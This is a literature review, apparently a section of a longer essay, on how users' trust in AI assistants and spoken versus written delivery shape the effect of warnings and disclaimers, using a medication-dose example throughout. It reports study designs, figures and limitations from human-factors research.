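### Trust and the decision to check

Users who trust an AI check its answers less, so they need warnings more. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were correct. Participants could search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

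Checking was largely a matter of habit. Eighty-two people visited sites that were not AI tools on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

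Yazan and colleagues describe this as the effect of prior trust, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task. Someone who had searched the web and found three mistakes in the chatbot's answers would probably have rated it lower. Some of the relationship may therefore come from checking affecting trust. The experiment also did not vary warnings, so it shows only what a warning would have to overcome.

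People who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer, and this mattered more than trust did. A warning that explains why a particular question is hard for an AI might produce the same doubt. But the doubters rejected right answers as well as wrong ones, so such a warning would need to appear on questions the chatbot is likely to get wrong.

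A friendly tone may partly cancel a warning. Participants who used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as those who used the neutral version (p = 0.03). The effect on right answers was similar but just short of statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people more likely to agree. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern with hedged replies. People relied on moderate phrases 57% of the time when the agent began with "I'm happy to help!", and a little under half the time with agents that never used the greeting.

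### Warnings for people who already trust the AI

Measuring trust before each answer avoids the problem of timing. In Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), *Adjust for Trust*, laypeople each answered 30 school science questions and doctors each diagnosed 30 fictional patients. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, made a final choice and then learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, so the researchers knew how much each person trusted it when the next answer appeared.

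Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. In both cases they saw the AI's stated confidence, which varied with the answer, but this was not enough to prevent overreliance when trust was high.

The researchers then had the AI give one or two reasons why its own answer might be wrong, but only when a user's trust was above 8. For example, it would diagnose bronchitis, explain why, and then describe another possibility. When trust was this high, the warnings reduced overreliance by 10–23% across the two tasks and made final decisions more accurate.

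A further experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was high, people who got no warning followed 56.4% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own first choice, compared with 42.4% in a group where the model could warn. These warnings were closer to being truly answer-specific, because the model attempted each question ten times and could give a reason for doubt only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. That should happen more often when the main answer is wrong.

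These results suggest that people who trust an AI do not simply ignore its warnings about itself. They do not show whether trusting users respond more or less than doubtful ones, because Srinivasan and Thomason did not compare the effect of the reasons at different levels of trust. They also did not assign trust at random; it depended on the AI's performance so far and on each person's characteristics.

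A forced ten-second pause, without any reasons for doubt, also reduced overreliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit of a warning may come from slowing people down. The benefit shrank when the AI gave reasons for doubt on every problem. In one setting, where the AI's stated confidence was too high, trusting users did worse when the AI always gave reasons than when it gave none.

An assistant in ordinary use would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of predicting trust from the course of the session, and the best method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's actual ratings. None of the methods reliably identified moments when trust was very high or very low.

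The experiment with risk cards is the most direct test of whether prior attitudes change a warning's effect. Zhou, Tu and colleagues asked participants beforehand how comfortable they were using AI for health questions, which is close to asking about trust. Comfort did not significantly change how far the cards lowered trust, and neither did familiarity with AI or frequency of use. On its face, this means that enthusiasts took the warning about as seriously as sceptics.

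That reading needs some caution. The experiment used a single question to measure comfort, and detecting a difference between two groups' reactions takes far more people than detecting the reaction itself. It also measured stated trust rather than behavior, so enthusiasts might still have acted on more of the AI's answers afterwards. The cards came from the researchers, so trusting the AI gave nobody an extra reason to believe the cards.

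Participants' knowledge of language models made more difference than their comfort. They had taken a two-question quiz on how the models work and how to treat their output. In the control group, those who scored lowest trusted AI the most. The cards lowered trust most among low scorers, bringing their trust closer to that of higher scorers. Low scorers' trust also had more room to drop, so they may not have been any more responsive to the warning.

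Some experienced users rejected the cards based on their own past use of AI. One wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used", and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. It is reasonable to weigh a general warning against one's own experience, and these users may have had a better model than the one in the examples. But their experience includes only the mistakes they noticed, and another participant admitted that some of the faulty replies had looked fine until the card explained what was wrong.

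## Spoken and written warnings before AI assistants

Almost all the warnings described so far were written. Many people now talk with AI assistants by voice, and speech could change how a warning works in three ways. A voice can reach someone who isn't looking at the screen or who would have stopped reading. Speech also makes the speaker more prominent relative to the content, so the listener's opinion of the speaker may count for more. And a listener can't go back over a sentence as a reader can. Psychologists studied all three effects before AI assistants existed, often with tape recordings.

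### Whether a voice gets more attention

Wogalter and Young (1991) compared how often people complied with spoken and printed warnings. Two of their experiments used a chemistry task in a laboratory, and the third took place in a shopping mall. More people complied when the warning was both printed and spoken than when it was only printed. Compliance with the spoken warning alone fell in between and did not differ reliably from either.

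These experiments showed an advantage for adding a spoken warning to a printed one. Part of that advantage could come from repetition, because people who got both had two chances to notice the warning. An assistant without a screen can give only spoken warnings, and the experiments did not show that these work better than printed warnings alone.

Wogalter, Kalsher and Racicot (1993) also found that a voice increased compliance. Barlow and Wogalter (1993) found that viewers of television commercials for alcohol remembered a warning better when it was both spoken and printed than when only printed.

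All these warnings concerned physical hazards, and none competed with advice from the same speaker. Someone handling chemicals in a laboratory had not heard the same speaker say a moment earlier that they were safe. The alcohol commercials come closest, since they promoted the drink they warned about, but viewers could presumably guess that the brewer had not volunteered the warning. In the dose case, by contrast, the assistant gives the figure and then immediately recommends a pharmacist in the same voice.

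A spoken warning also stands out when most other information is in print. It loses that contrast when an assistant speaks its whole answer, since the dose and the warning come in the same voice. It is still harder to skip than a written warning, because a reader can stop at the dose, while a listener has to hear the next sentence or interrupt it. Speech should therefore help most by getting daily users to notice the warning, the stage at which familiarity probably harms their response most, unless they have learned to interrupt the assistant once they hear the dose.

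### Whether a voice makes the speaker matter more

Chaiken and Eagly (1983) gave people a persuasive message in print, on audiotape or on videotape, from either a likable or an unlikable speaker. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) adapted the procedure and shows roughly what it involved. Participants in the 2005 study first read an interview in which the speaker either praised or criticised his new university and its students. The speech then gave five arguments, in about 700 words, for changing the academic calendar, so the speaker's likability had no bearing on whether he was right.

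Published accounts differ on what Chaiken and Eagly found, which matters because people usually hear assistants without seeing them. Stiff and Mongeau (2016) report in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* that the likable speaker was more persuasive on video than in audio or print, and that the reverse was true of the unlikable speaker. On that account, a voice alone has the same effect as text. Skalski and Tamborini instead report that both audio and video made the likable speaker more persuasive than print did, and the unlikable speaker less persuasive.

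The second account is more likely to be right. Choriki (1984), in *Source versus message cues in persuasion*, quotes the original article's hypothesis that a communicator's characteristics will have more influence in "videotaped or audiotaped, rather than written, form". The hypothesis covers audio as well as video, and Choriki reports that Chaiken and Eagly found fairly strong support for it.

Other experiments suggest that sound alone is enough to make a source's likability matter more. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics* (Hyman, 2006) reports an experiment in which female college students read or listened to an advertisement for a mobile phone. They had first read something good or bad about either the source's likability or the source's expertise. Likability affected their attitude towards the phone more when they heard the advertisement, and expertise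 affected it more when they read it.

If this holds for assistants, the effect of speech depends on why the user trusts the assistant. Someone who finds it pleasant company may be more influenced by its spoken answers than by its written ones, while someone who trusts its knowledge of pharmacology may be less influenced by the spoken ones. Companies can make a voice warmer without making the answers more accurate. Even in text, as an earlier section described, users agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm.

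Hyman did not vary trustworthiness, the quality that seemed to matter most in the retraction experiments. Stiff and Mongeau describe two studies from the 1970s that did. Live and video messages focused people's attention on the source more than written ones did, which made a trustworthy source more persuasive and an untrustworthy one less so. But the live and video audiences could see the speaker, so it is still unknown whether a voice alone has the same effect.

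Chaiken and Eagly also never measured how much attention people paid to the speaker, as Skalski and Tamborini point out. They inferred it from the pattern of persuasion. They argued that print favours careful processing of the arguments, while audio and video favour simple rules such as "I like him, so he is probably right". The same results could arise if listeners missed more of the arguments and had little besides the speaker to judge by.

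Research on hesitant speech gives the rule-of-thumb explanation some support. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* compared print, audio and audiovisual messages in powerful language and in powerless language, which is full of hesitant phrases such as "I guess" and "sort of". The medium changed how much this style affected people's attitude to the speaker's recommendation, but not how much it affected their opinion of the speaker. Readers judged the recommendation more by its arguments, while listeners and viewers judged it more by the speaker. A hedge such as "I may be wrong" could therefore weaken an answer more when people hear it than when they read it, which would favour spoken warnings.

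All of this may apply less to people who care about the topic. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), the likability of a message's author did not affect readers who were highly involved in the topic. A woman deciding how much of a drug to take is also highly involved, but Chaiken's readers had arguments to examine. If she has only a number to go on, she may still rely on her opinion of the assistant.

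### What listeners cannot reread

Speech is most likely to cause trouble when the content is hard to follow. *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* (Chaiken, 1975) reports an experiment in which about 250 people read a law student's arguments about a legal case, heard them or watched them on video. The arguments were in either easy or difficult language. A well-known 1976 paper by Chaiken and Eagly appears to report the same experiment, as its set-up and results closely match. The table shows how far each group's opinion moved towards the law student's position, compared with a control group.

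| Message | Written | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

The difficult message was about twice as persuasive in writing as in audio, a statistically reliable difference. The easy message was more persuasive in audio, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Comprehension explains part of this. Across the easy and difficult versions of the message, readers recalled an average of 2.37 arguments, compared with 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers. The gap came mostly from the difficult message, since people understood the easy one about equally well in every medium. Listeners and viewers also found the difficult message much less pleasant. Recall and pleasantness each helped predict how much people's opinions changed, and pleasantness was the slightly stronger predictor.

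By these standards, "I may be wrong about this; check with a pharmacist" is an easy message, and so is a dose, so neither should lose much when spoken. Chaiken also describes an earlier experiment by Westover (1958), in which students did equally well on a test whether they read the questions or heard them. Each question was a few sentences at most, and the students could ask to hear it again, as a user can usually ask an assistant to repeat itself. But the students knew they needed every question, while a user who has missed a warning doesn't know to ask for a repeat.

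A more informative warning is harder to follow by ear. For example, an assistant might tell a user that the dose limit is lower for people with liver disease, that some cold remedies contain the same drug, and that it is unsure which of two formulations she has. On a screen, she could compare each point with the box in her hand, but if she hears the warning, she may forget the second point by the time she has understood the third. Specific reasons for doubt helped trusting users in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, but those reasons were given in writing, and they are the kind of content that is hardest to follow by ear.

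A spoken answer is also harder to check, because the listener can't reread it. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested may have worked by prompting people to reread the advice. A listener would have to remember the reasoning well enough to find a flaw, or consult someone else.

Whether people remember more from speech or writing may depend on their education. Stiff and Mongeau cite research on news in which people with no more than a high-school education remembered more from television than from newspapers or the internet, while people with advanced degrees remembered more from written news. Television adds pictures to the voice, so this is weak evidence about smart speakers, but it suggests that writing is not clearer for everyone.

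A speaker can also convey doubt by tone of voice. Chaiken had the law student deliver his arguments either confidently or not. People noticed the difference, rating the confident delivery 3.61 and the unconfident one 6.18 on a 15-point scale where 1 meant "definitely confident". Confident delivery was slightly more persuasive overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was largest for the difficult message in audio, where opinions moved by 2.87 with confident delivery and 1.78 with unconfident delivery. The group that heard the unconfident version of that message was the only one in the experiment whose opinions did not differ reliably from the control group's.

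An assistant that only sounds unsure probably can't rely on users to lower their confidence by much. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the finding that hesitant wording affects a recommendation differently when people hear it. One possible reason is that a speaker who uses wording such as "I guess" openly expresses doubt, while a shaky voice may only mean that the speaker is nervous.

### When one voice describes both benefits and risks

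*Language modality influences risk perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) came closer than any of the experiments above to having a single speaker say both why people should welcome something and why they should be careful. In its three experiments, 984 people read or heard short descriptions of new technologies, including a flu drug and vaccine strips. Each description listed both advantages and disadvantages, in the same words whether read or heard. Participants then rated how risky and how beneficial each technology seemed, from 1 to 9.

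In the first two experiments, the average ratings were:

| | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: risk | 5.21 | 5.57 |
| Experiment 1: benefit | 7.58 | 7.19 |
| Experiment 2: risk | 5.48 | 5.82 |
| Experiment 2: benefit | 7.51 | 7.32 |

In the first experiment, listeners rated the technologies' benefits above their risks by 2.37 points, compared with 1.62 for readers. In the second, the margins were 2.03 and 1.50. The difference in margin between listeners and readers was statistically significant in the first experiment, but the drop in perceived risk (p = 0.096) and the rise in perceived benefit (p = 0.068) were not significant separately. Speech therefore made the technologies sound better overall, but this result doesn't establish that it made them sound safer.

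The researchers tried to rule out the speaker's personality as the cause. Readers also saw his photograph and heard him give the general instructions, so both groups knew who he was. The second experiment added a female speaker, and the effect did not depend on which speaker people heard. Geipel and colleagues attribute the effect partly to listeners feeling more positively about the technologies, since people who feel good about something tend to judge it more beneficial and less risky.

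This result is discouraging for spoken warnings. The disadvantages were in effect warnings about the product, and they counted for less relative to the advantages when one voice delivered both, even though every participant got the same list. But the effect was small, and the speaker was warning about a drug or a gadget, not that he might have his facts wrong. Listeners who felt warmly towards vaccine strips might still have taken a warning about his facts seriously.

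In the third experiment, whether people listened or read made a difference only for new technologies. Their ratings of nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food were about the same either way, probably because they already had settled feelings about these. A common painkiller is familiar too, so the woman's view of it may not depend on whether she reads or hears the answer. Someone asking about a medicine her doctor has just prescribed for the first time is more like the participants who were swayed by speech. Geipel and colleagues mention health questions like these, since Britain's National Health Service arranged in 2019 for Amazon's Alexa to answer them from the service's website.

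### Written labels on audio and video

A written warning can work for audio and video as well as for text. Lussier-Daigneault (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Warnings on Multimodal Disinformation*, showed 533 people a piece of climate-change disinformation as a video, an audio clip or a text. Half of them first saw a generic written warning. The warning made the content seem less credible and people less willing to engage with it. These effects did not differ significantly between video, audio and text.

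The experiment varied the form of the content but kept the warning in writing, so it cannot show how well a spoken warning works. It suggests that people can apply a written warning to something they hear. A phone assistant could therefore speak the dose and show the warning on the screen, but a user with her phone in her pocket would not see it.

The 533 participants were split into six groups of about 90, so a moderate difference between the media could easily have gone undetected. The conditions were also easier than in the dose case, because the warning came before the content and participants had no reason to think that whoever issued the warning had also written the content. Lussier-Daigneault suggests that general scepticism about social media content may have overridden any effect of the medium, but a devoted user has nearly the opposite attitude to her assistant.

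### What a trusted voice should do to a warning

For a short warning about a simple answer, such as a dose, speech should make the warning harder to miss and have little effect on comprehension. Much then depends on the speaker's prominence, and it is uncertain whether that helps or hinders the warning. If a user likes her assistant, its voice could make the dose, the warning, or both more convincing.

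Suppose that people who read the answer are 90% sure the dose is right and that half of them notice the warning. As in earlier examples, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 6, so those who notice it drop to 60%. If people take the dose whenever they are more than 80% sure, half of them will take it. Now suppose that 90% of listeners notice the warning. If hearing the answer doesn't make them more confident in it, only 10% will take the dose, so speech helps. But if the voice raises their initial confidence to 97%, those who notice the warning will still be 84% sure, and everyone will take the dose. The extra confidence cancels the whole benefit of the extra attention. To prevent that, the voice would also have to increase the weight people give the warning, from a ratio of 6 to a little over 8.

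(No experiment has measured how much a voice adds to confidence in a factual answer. The example shows only that a small rise near the top of the scale can matter more than a large rise in the number of people who notice the warning.)

People are less likely to skip a spoken warning than a written one, which is a reason for an assistant to say exactly what is doubtful and why. But each added condition makes the warning harder to follow, and people who find a spoken message difficult also find it unpleasant. The best spoken warning may therefore be short and name a single action, with the reasons in writing for anyone who wants them. In Wogalter and Young's experiments, roughly this combination of voice and print worked best.

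The effect of speech on memory is harder to predict. Geipel and colleagues cite research showing that people often recognise and recall spoken material better than written material over short periods, particularly its order. That should favour a spoken warning at the end of an answer, at least for a minute or two. But Chaiken's listeners remembered fewer arguments than readers did. If a sleeper effect later leaves a user remembering the dose but not the warning, she can look up both in a written conversation, but not in a spoken one if the app keeps no transcript.

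An assistant could also give the warning in a second, unfamiliar voice. That voice would stand out from the answer and attract some of the attention that a voice received in laboratory studies, but the warning would lose any credibility it gained from the assistant's own voice.

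## Spoken answers and warnings from AI assistants

If hearing an answer makes people believe it more, a warning about that answer has to lower their belief by more. Experiments suggest that people find flawed answers slightly more credible when they hear them than when they read them as web text, but the difference is smaller and less consistent when the written version also comes from a chatbot. Most of this work predates 2025 and used older synthetic voices and weaker models, so the results may not hold for current systems. The researchers also measured credibility on rating scales, so we can't use their results directly in Bayes' rule.

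### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports two online experiments with 399 and 398 people in Germany. Each participant received six answers from a fictional service called Yoursearch. One group read them as search-engine snippets, and the other heard the voice of Amazon's Alexa read the same words. Three answers were accurate, and three contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. Participants rated the credibility of each answer from 1 to 7.

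| | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: accurate answers | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Experiment 1: inaccurate answers | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Experiment 2: accurate answers | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Experiment 2: inaccurate answers | 5.24 | 5.56 |

Overall, listeners rated the answers about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than readers did. Most of that gap came from the inaccurate answers, which most need a warning but seemed less suspicious when spoken.

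In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz illustrates the problem with an answer about appendicitis that first listed the most common symptoms, then stated that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms. A reader can go back and see that the two sentences contradict each other, while a listener has to remember the first one. Utz reports that people recognised such contradictions less often in speech. However, the experiments recorded credibility ratings, so some listeners may have noticed a contradiction without lowering their rating.

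The woman who asks about a painkiller also hears a dose and then a sentence that casts doubt on it. Listeners who accepted the appendicitis answer might accept both of these sentences too, without using the warning to reconsider the dose. But "I may be wrong about this" refers directly to the dose, so listeners should notice the connection more easily than they would notice an accidental contradiction.

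Gaiser and Utz also varied whether each answer cited a reputable source such as a public authority, a weak one such as a lifestyle magazine, or none. Named sources worked about equally well in written and spoken answers. In the first experiment, citing a weak source instead of a reputable one lowered ratings by 0.35 points for readers and 0.40 for listeners.

In the first experiment, readers rated unsourced answers (5.37) about as low as those from weak sources (5.30), but listeners rated them (5.79) about as high as those from reputable sources (5.80). In the second experiment, neither readers nor listeners penalised a missing source, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Utz (2024), in *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation*, describes only the pattern from the first experiment.

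Listeners can learn from the absence of a warning only if they notice it. They may overlook it if they also overlook missing sources, but an experiment on restaurant choices suggests otherwise. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024), people were more likely to mention a restaurant's missing grade when it was withheld in a conversation than in a Yelp listing, and more likely still if they heard a pause. Perhaps people notice an omission when the conversation has led them to expect something.

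### Speech or conversation

Someone who turns off an assistant's voice will usually read a chat reply, not a search snippet. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared spoken answers with chat replies. Across two experiments, 1,222 people received the same information as a Wikipedia entry, as a reply that ChatGPT appeared to type out, or as speech from Alexa. Some of it contained factual errors or contradictions, and appendicitis was again among the topics. Participants only watched or listened and did not ask the questions themselves.

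In both experiments, people found the information more credible when it came from Alexa than from Wikipedia, and they were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones with Alexa. In the first experiment, people also found Alexa's answers more credible than ChatGPT's and were worse at spotting the inaccurate ones, but neither difference was significant in the second. Removing the brand names made no difference.

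Part of the apparent effect of speech therefore probably comes from conversation. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found a similar effect without audio. People rated false health texts as more credible when the texts appeared as a conversation with a language model than when they appeared as an online article.

Anderl and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted each type of source in general. Participants trusted online encyclopaedias most, and much more than chatbots and voice assistants, which is the reverse of how they rated the actual answers. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor guide to which format made wrong information most believable. The researchers also question whether a disclaimer is enough, because participants already had some general doubts about these systems but did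 not apply them to the particular answers they received.

Many assistants show their words on a screen while speaking them. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested this combination with 2,165 American adults, who put 20 scripted questions to a simulated language model. Everyone saw the answers, and the half or so who also heard a synthetic voice read them rated them as more accurate. These listeners could reread every word, so the difficulty of remembering speech can't fully explain its effect on credibility.

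The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. The last result is the most reassuring for the dose case, although it concerns only what people said they would do. The voice also raised accuracy ratings less on medication questions, one of which asked for the usual dose of an antibiotic. One medication answer ended with advice to consult a healthcare provider, but every participant received that advice, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

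### Experiments that favoured text or found no difference

Voorveld and Araujo (2020), in *How social cues in virtual assistants influence concerns and persuasion*, found an advantage for text. They asked 180 people to imagine making a chocolate dessert for friends and asking a virtual assistant which brand of chocolate to buy. The assistant recommended a fictional brand by speaking through a smart speaker, by speaking through a phone or by showing text on a phone. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to follow the recommendation was 4.63 for text, 4.47 for the phone's voice and 3.97 for the smart speaker.

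Only the difference between text and the smart speaker was statistically significant. Speech from the phone did nearly as well as text on its screen, so the device may have mattered more than whether the message was spoken. People worried most about security when they imagined using the smart speaker. The form of the message did not affect people's opinion of the brand. A recommendation to buy something may also raise suspicion that a factual answer doesn't.

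In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to a chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot and a homemade talking robot. Sixteen people used all three to look up health information. They trusted information from the chat page significantly more than information from the robot, but not significantly more than information from the Echo Dot (p = 0.628). In interviews, participants said that text was easier to process and let them return to anything they had forgotten. One admitted to doing "like a million other things in the meantime" when listening. A study of 16 people could easily miss an effect as small as the one Gaiser and Utz found.

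Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had people use ChatGPT by text or speech for story-based tasks that called for careful reasoning. Those who used speech reported more trust in technology in general (a difference of 0.59 standard deviations, p = 0.019). The two groups did not differ significantly in how truthful they thought ChatGPT was or how much they doubted its accuracy. The questionnaire had nine items, and the trust difference would not be significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons.

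Voice may still affect how carefully people work with an assistant. A pilot study by Shi and Xue (2026), *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, found that people who worked with an AI by voice produced worse results on tasks with strict rules. The gap between how much they trusted the AI and how much trust was warranted also seemed to widen, though this was only a tendency in the data. Shi and Xue suggest that easy conversation removes the friction that normally makes people think, but leaves them feeling that they have thought.

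These results suggest that switching the same assistant from text to voice is unlikely to make most people much surer of a correct, simple answer. The earlier example, in which a voice raised confidence from 90% to 97% and so cancelled the benefit of a more noticeable warning, therefore looks rather pessimistic. A rise that large is more plausible when the answer has a flaw that people would have caught if they had read it.

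### Hearing a disclaimer

A small 2020 experiment tested a spoken warning on a problem close to the dose case (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*). The 32 participants asked four simulated voice assistants one medication question each. In one scenario, a person with asthma who takes a blood thinner wants something for a headache, and the assistant lists common painkillers, including aspirin. Clinicians had judged that all four answers could harm the person in the scenario. After half of the answers, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

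Participants then described what they would do. They chose to contact a health professional after 19 of the 64 answers with the disclaimer (30%) and 4 of the 64 without it (6%). That is a large effect for one sentence, but participants still planned to do something else after most of the answers that included it. They chose to follow the harmful advice after 54 of all 128 answers. The disclaimer's benefit could also be smaller than it looks, because some of the additional people who chose to contact a professional may otherwise have looked for more information rather than taken the drug.

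The experiment contained a second, unintended warning. Before answering, each assistant repeated the question, either correctly or garbled with errors based on real speech-recognition mistakes. A garbled question suggests that the answer may not fit, so it works much like an answer-specific warning. People followed the advice after 33 of the 64 correct repetitions and 21 of the 64 garbled ones. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the disclaimer's effect. Bickmore and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, but their test statistic would normally correspond to about 0.08.

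An assistant that repeats a question correctly could reassure people without good reason. One participant explained their trust in a conversational assistant (CA) by saying, "I said 'this.' You [the CA] listened". Hearing the question correctly is a sign of good speech recognition, but it is little evidence that the assistant knows which painkillers are safe with a blood thinner.

The interviews also gave mixed evidence on whether a warning makes an assistant seem honest. Some participants said the disclaimer made the assistant more credible, and one liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another found the advice more credible without one. A disclaimer can evidently improve someone's opinion of the product while lowering their opinion of the answer. Others thought it stated the obvious or existed to protect the company. Seventeen of the 32 participants preferred an assistant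 that had used a disclaimer, so there was no clear preference.

Several participants complained that the disclaimer made the spoken answer longer and harder to follow. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's ratings of AI responses in text and audio. In one case, a user asked for an interesting fact about fish and the AI gave three. A reader praised the response for giving facts "as requested", while a listener complained that it "went off course". A warning that seems thorough in text may therefore sound like filler when spoken, particularly if it comes with every answer. Some of Bickmore's participants predicted they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time.

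All the advice in the experiment was bad, so a warning that made people reject every answer would have looked fully effective. The participants were also new to the assistants, and none of them read the disclaimer as text. The results show that a spoken disclaimer can change what people say they will do, but not whether speech works better than text or whether a disclaimer would work better from a trusted assistant than from an unfamiliar one.

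### A voice that suggests measuring again

A warning may be more useful when it gives people something specific to do. *Second Chances* (2026) reports two experiments on a voice interface for nuclear inspectors. In the first, participants checked a container's seal for tampering. The interface suggested that they measure again, required them to, or did neither. A suggestion to remeasure is similar to "check with a pharmacist" because it implies that the first reading may be wrong and offers a way to find out.

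Participants who received the suggestion trusted the interface more. They were also more accurate on true negatives (presumably intact seals that the interface had correctly passed) but slower to respond to false positives. In the second experiment, participants measured nuclear material. Most reported similar trust whatever the interface did, but those who noticed a difference preferred the version that suggested remeasuring. Participants also responded faster and complied more often when the interface recommended remeasuring.

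This is some of the better evidence that a spoken expression of doubt can increase trust, but the increase was clear in only one of the two experiments, and a second measurement is much easier to get than a pharmacist late at night. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface*, explain that participants in their team's seal experiments saw much of the information they needed and heard only the output of a simulated tamper detector. They could judge whether the voice was right by looking at the seal, but the woman with the painkiller can't check a dose by looking at it.

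### Uncertain forecasts by ear

Doubt is harder to use when it comes as a set of numbers. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, asked people to decide whether to salt the roads before a cold night. Salting cost $1,000 from a fictional budget, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $3,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. The best policy was therefore to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. The 218 participants whose answers the researchers analysed made 12 decisions each, using a graph with its scale, a written forecast or a spoken one. (The written and spoken forecasts came with the same graph without its scale.)

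The written and spoken forecasts used the same wording, giving the most likely temperature, a range with a 50% chance and the full range, with hedges such as "might" and "could potentially". Speech led people to leave the roads unsalted more often when the chance of freezing was high. Average trust on a 0 to 10 scale was 6.7 for speech, 6.3 for text and 6.1 for the graph alone, but these differences were not statistically significant.

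Speech produced more overcautious decisions than expected, as well as more risky ones. The temperature at which people switched from salting to not salting did not differ significantly between the three kinds of forecast. Listeners seem to have made more mistakes in both directions, as we would expect if they had trouble keeping several numbers in mind. A typical spoken forecast lasted about 30 seconds, most people played it once, and only 8% wrote anything down.

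Listeners were still more confident in their decisions than readers (85.5% against 82.4%). Worse decisions made with more confidence are a concern for detailed spoken warnings, even when the voice does not increase trust. This matters less for a line such as "check with a pharmacist", which contains no numbers to remember. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found higher trust in speech, but its forecasts had no graph. The later study included one, which 11% of participants said they disliked or found confusing.

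### When the voice sounds surer than the words

The tone of a spoken warning can conflict with its wording. If an assistant states a dose and then says "I may be wrong about this" in the same smooth, unhurried voice, its voice doesn't convey the doubt. People often hesitate when they are unsure, so a listener may take the even tone as a sign that the assistant doesn't mean the warning.

Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose the woman is 90% sure of the dose, and the warning's wording is 6 times as likely if the dose is wrong as if it is right. The warning should lower her confidence to 60%. Suppose she also assumes that a warning would sound assured 30% of the time when the dose is wrong and 90% of the time when it is right, as it might with a person. The assured tone then cuts the ratio from 6 to 2, and her confidence falls only to 82%. If the synthetic voice always sounds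 assured, its tone carries no information, and she has discounted the warning by treating the assistant like a human speaker.

Whether people do this with synthetic voices is largely untested. Stokes and colleagues tried to make their forecasts sound uncertain by slowing hedge words to 65% of normal speed and lowering their pitch by 5%. They did this in all six voices, so they could not compare it with ordinary delivery. The choice of voice had no significant effect on decisions or trust. Voices with a higher pitch for their gender made listeners slightly more confident in their own decisions, by about two percentage points for each standard deviation of pitch.

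Other research that Stokes and colleagues review suggests that tone affects impressions more reliably than it affects actions. Listeners tend to find faster speech more credible and lower-pitched voices more competent and trustworthy. But in an economic game by Knight and colleagues, changing the voice did not significantly affect how much people invested. They responded instead to how their partner behaved. Someone who uses an assistant daily has seen plenty of its past behaviour, so its tone may matter less to her than to someone hearing it for the first time.

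Newer voices could make the conflict worse. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), the information systems researcher Anuschka Schmitt argues that people overestimate what a system can do when it sounds lifelike. She bases this on a review of earlier research and real products, not a new experiment. The same advances should also let designers make a voice sound convincingly unsure. Cohn and colleagues recommend using speech mainly when a model is likely to be right and otherwise adding audible signs of uncertainty.

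Such signs would help only if they followed the model's actual confidence. Hesitating before every medical answer would amount to a generic notice, but hesitating more often before wrong answers would give an answer-specific warning without adding any words, which would avoid the complaint that spoken disclaimers are too long. A simple experiment could test this by having the same synthetic voice give the same answer and warning with either an assured or a hesitant delivery, but none of the studies described here did so.

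### Trust, warnings and modality in one experiment

None of these studies varied trust in the assistant, the presence of a warning and the form of the message together. The table shows how the closest studies treated each factor. It includes two from earlier sections, the experiment in which Zhou, Tu and colleagues showed people cards about the risks of AI and Lussier-Daigneault's experiment on climate disinformation.

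| Experiment | Trust | Warning | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaiser and Utz | Varied for the cited source | None | Text or voice |
| Bickmore and colleagues | Not varied | Present or absent | Voice only |
| *Second Chances* | Measured as a result | Suggestion to remeasure, requirement or neither | Voice only |
| Stokes and colleagues | Measured as a result | Hedges in every written and spoken forecast | Graph, text or voice |
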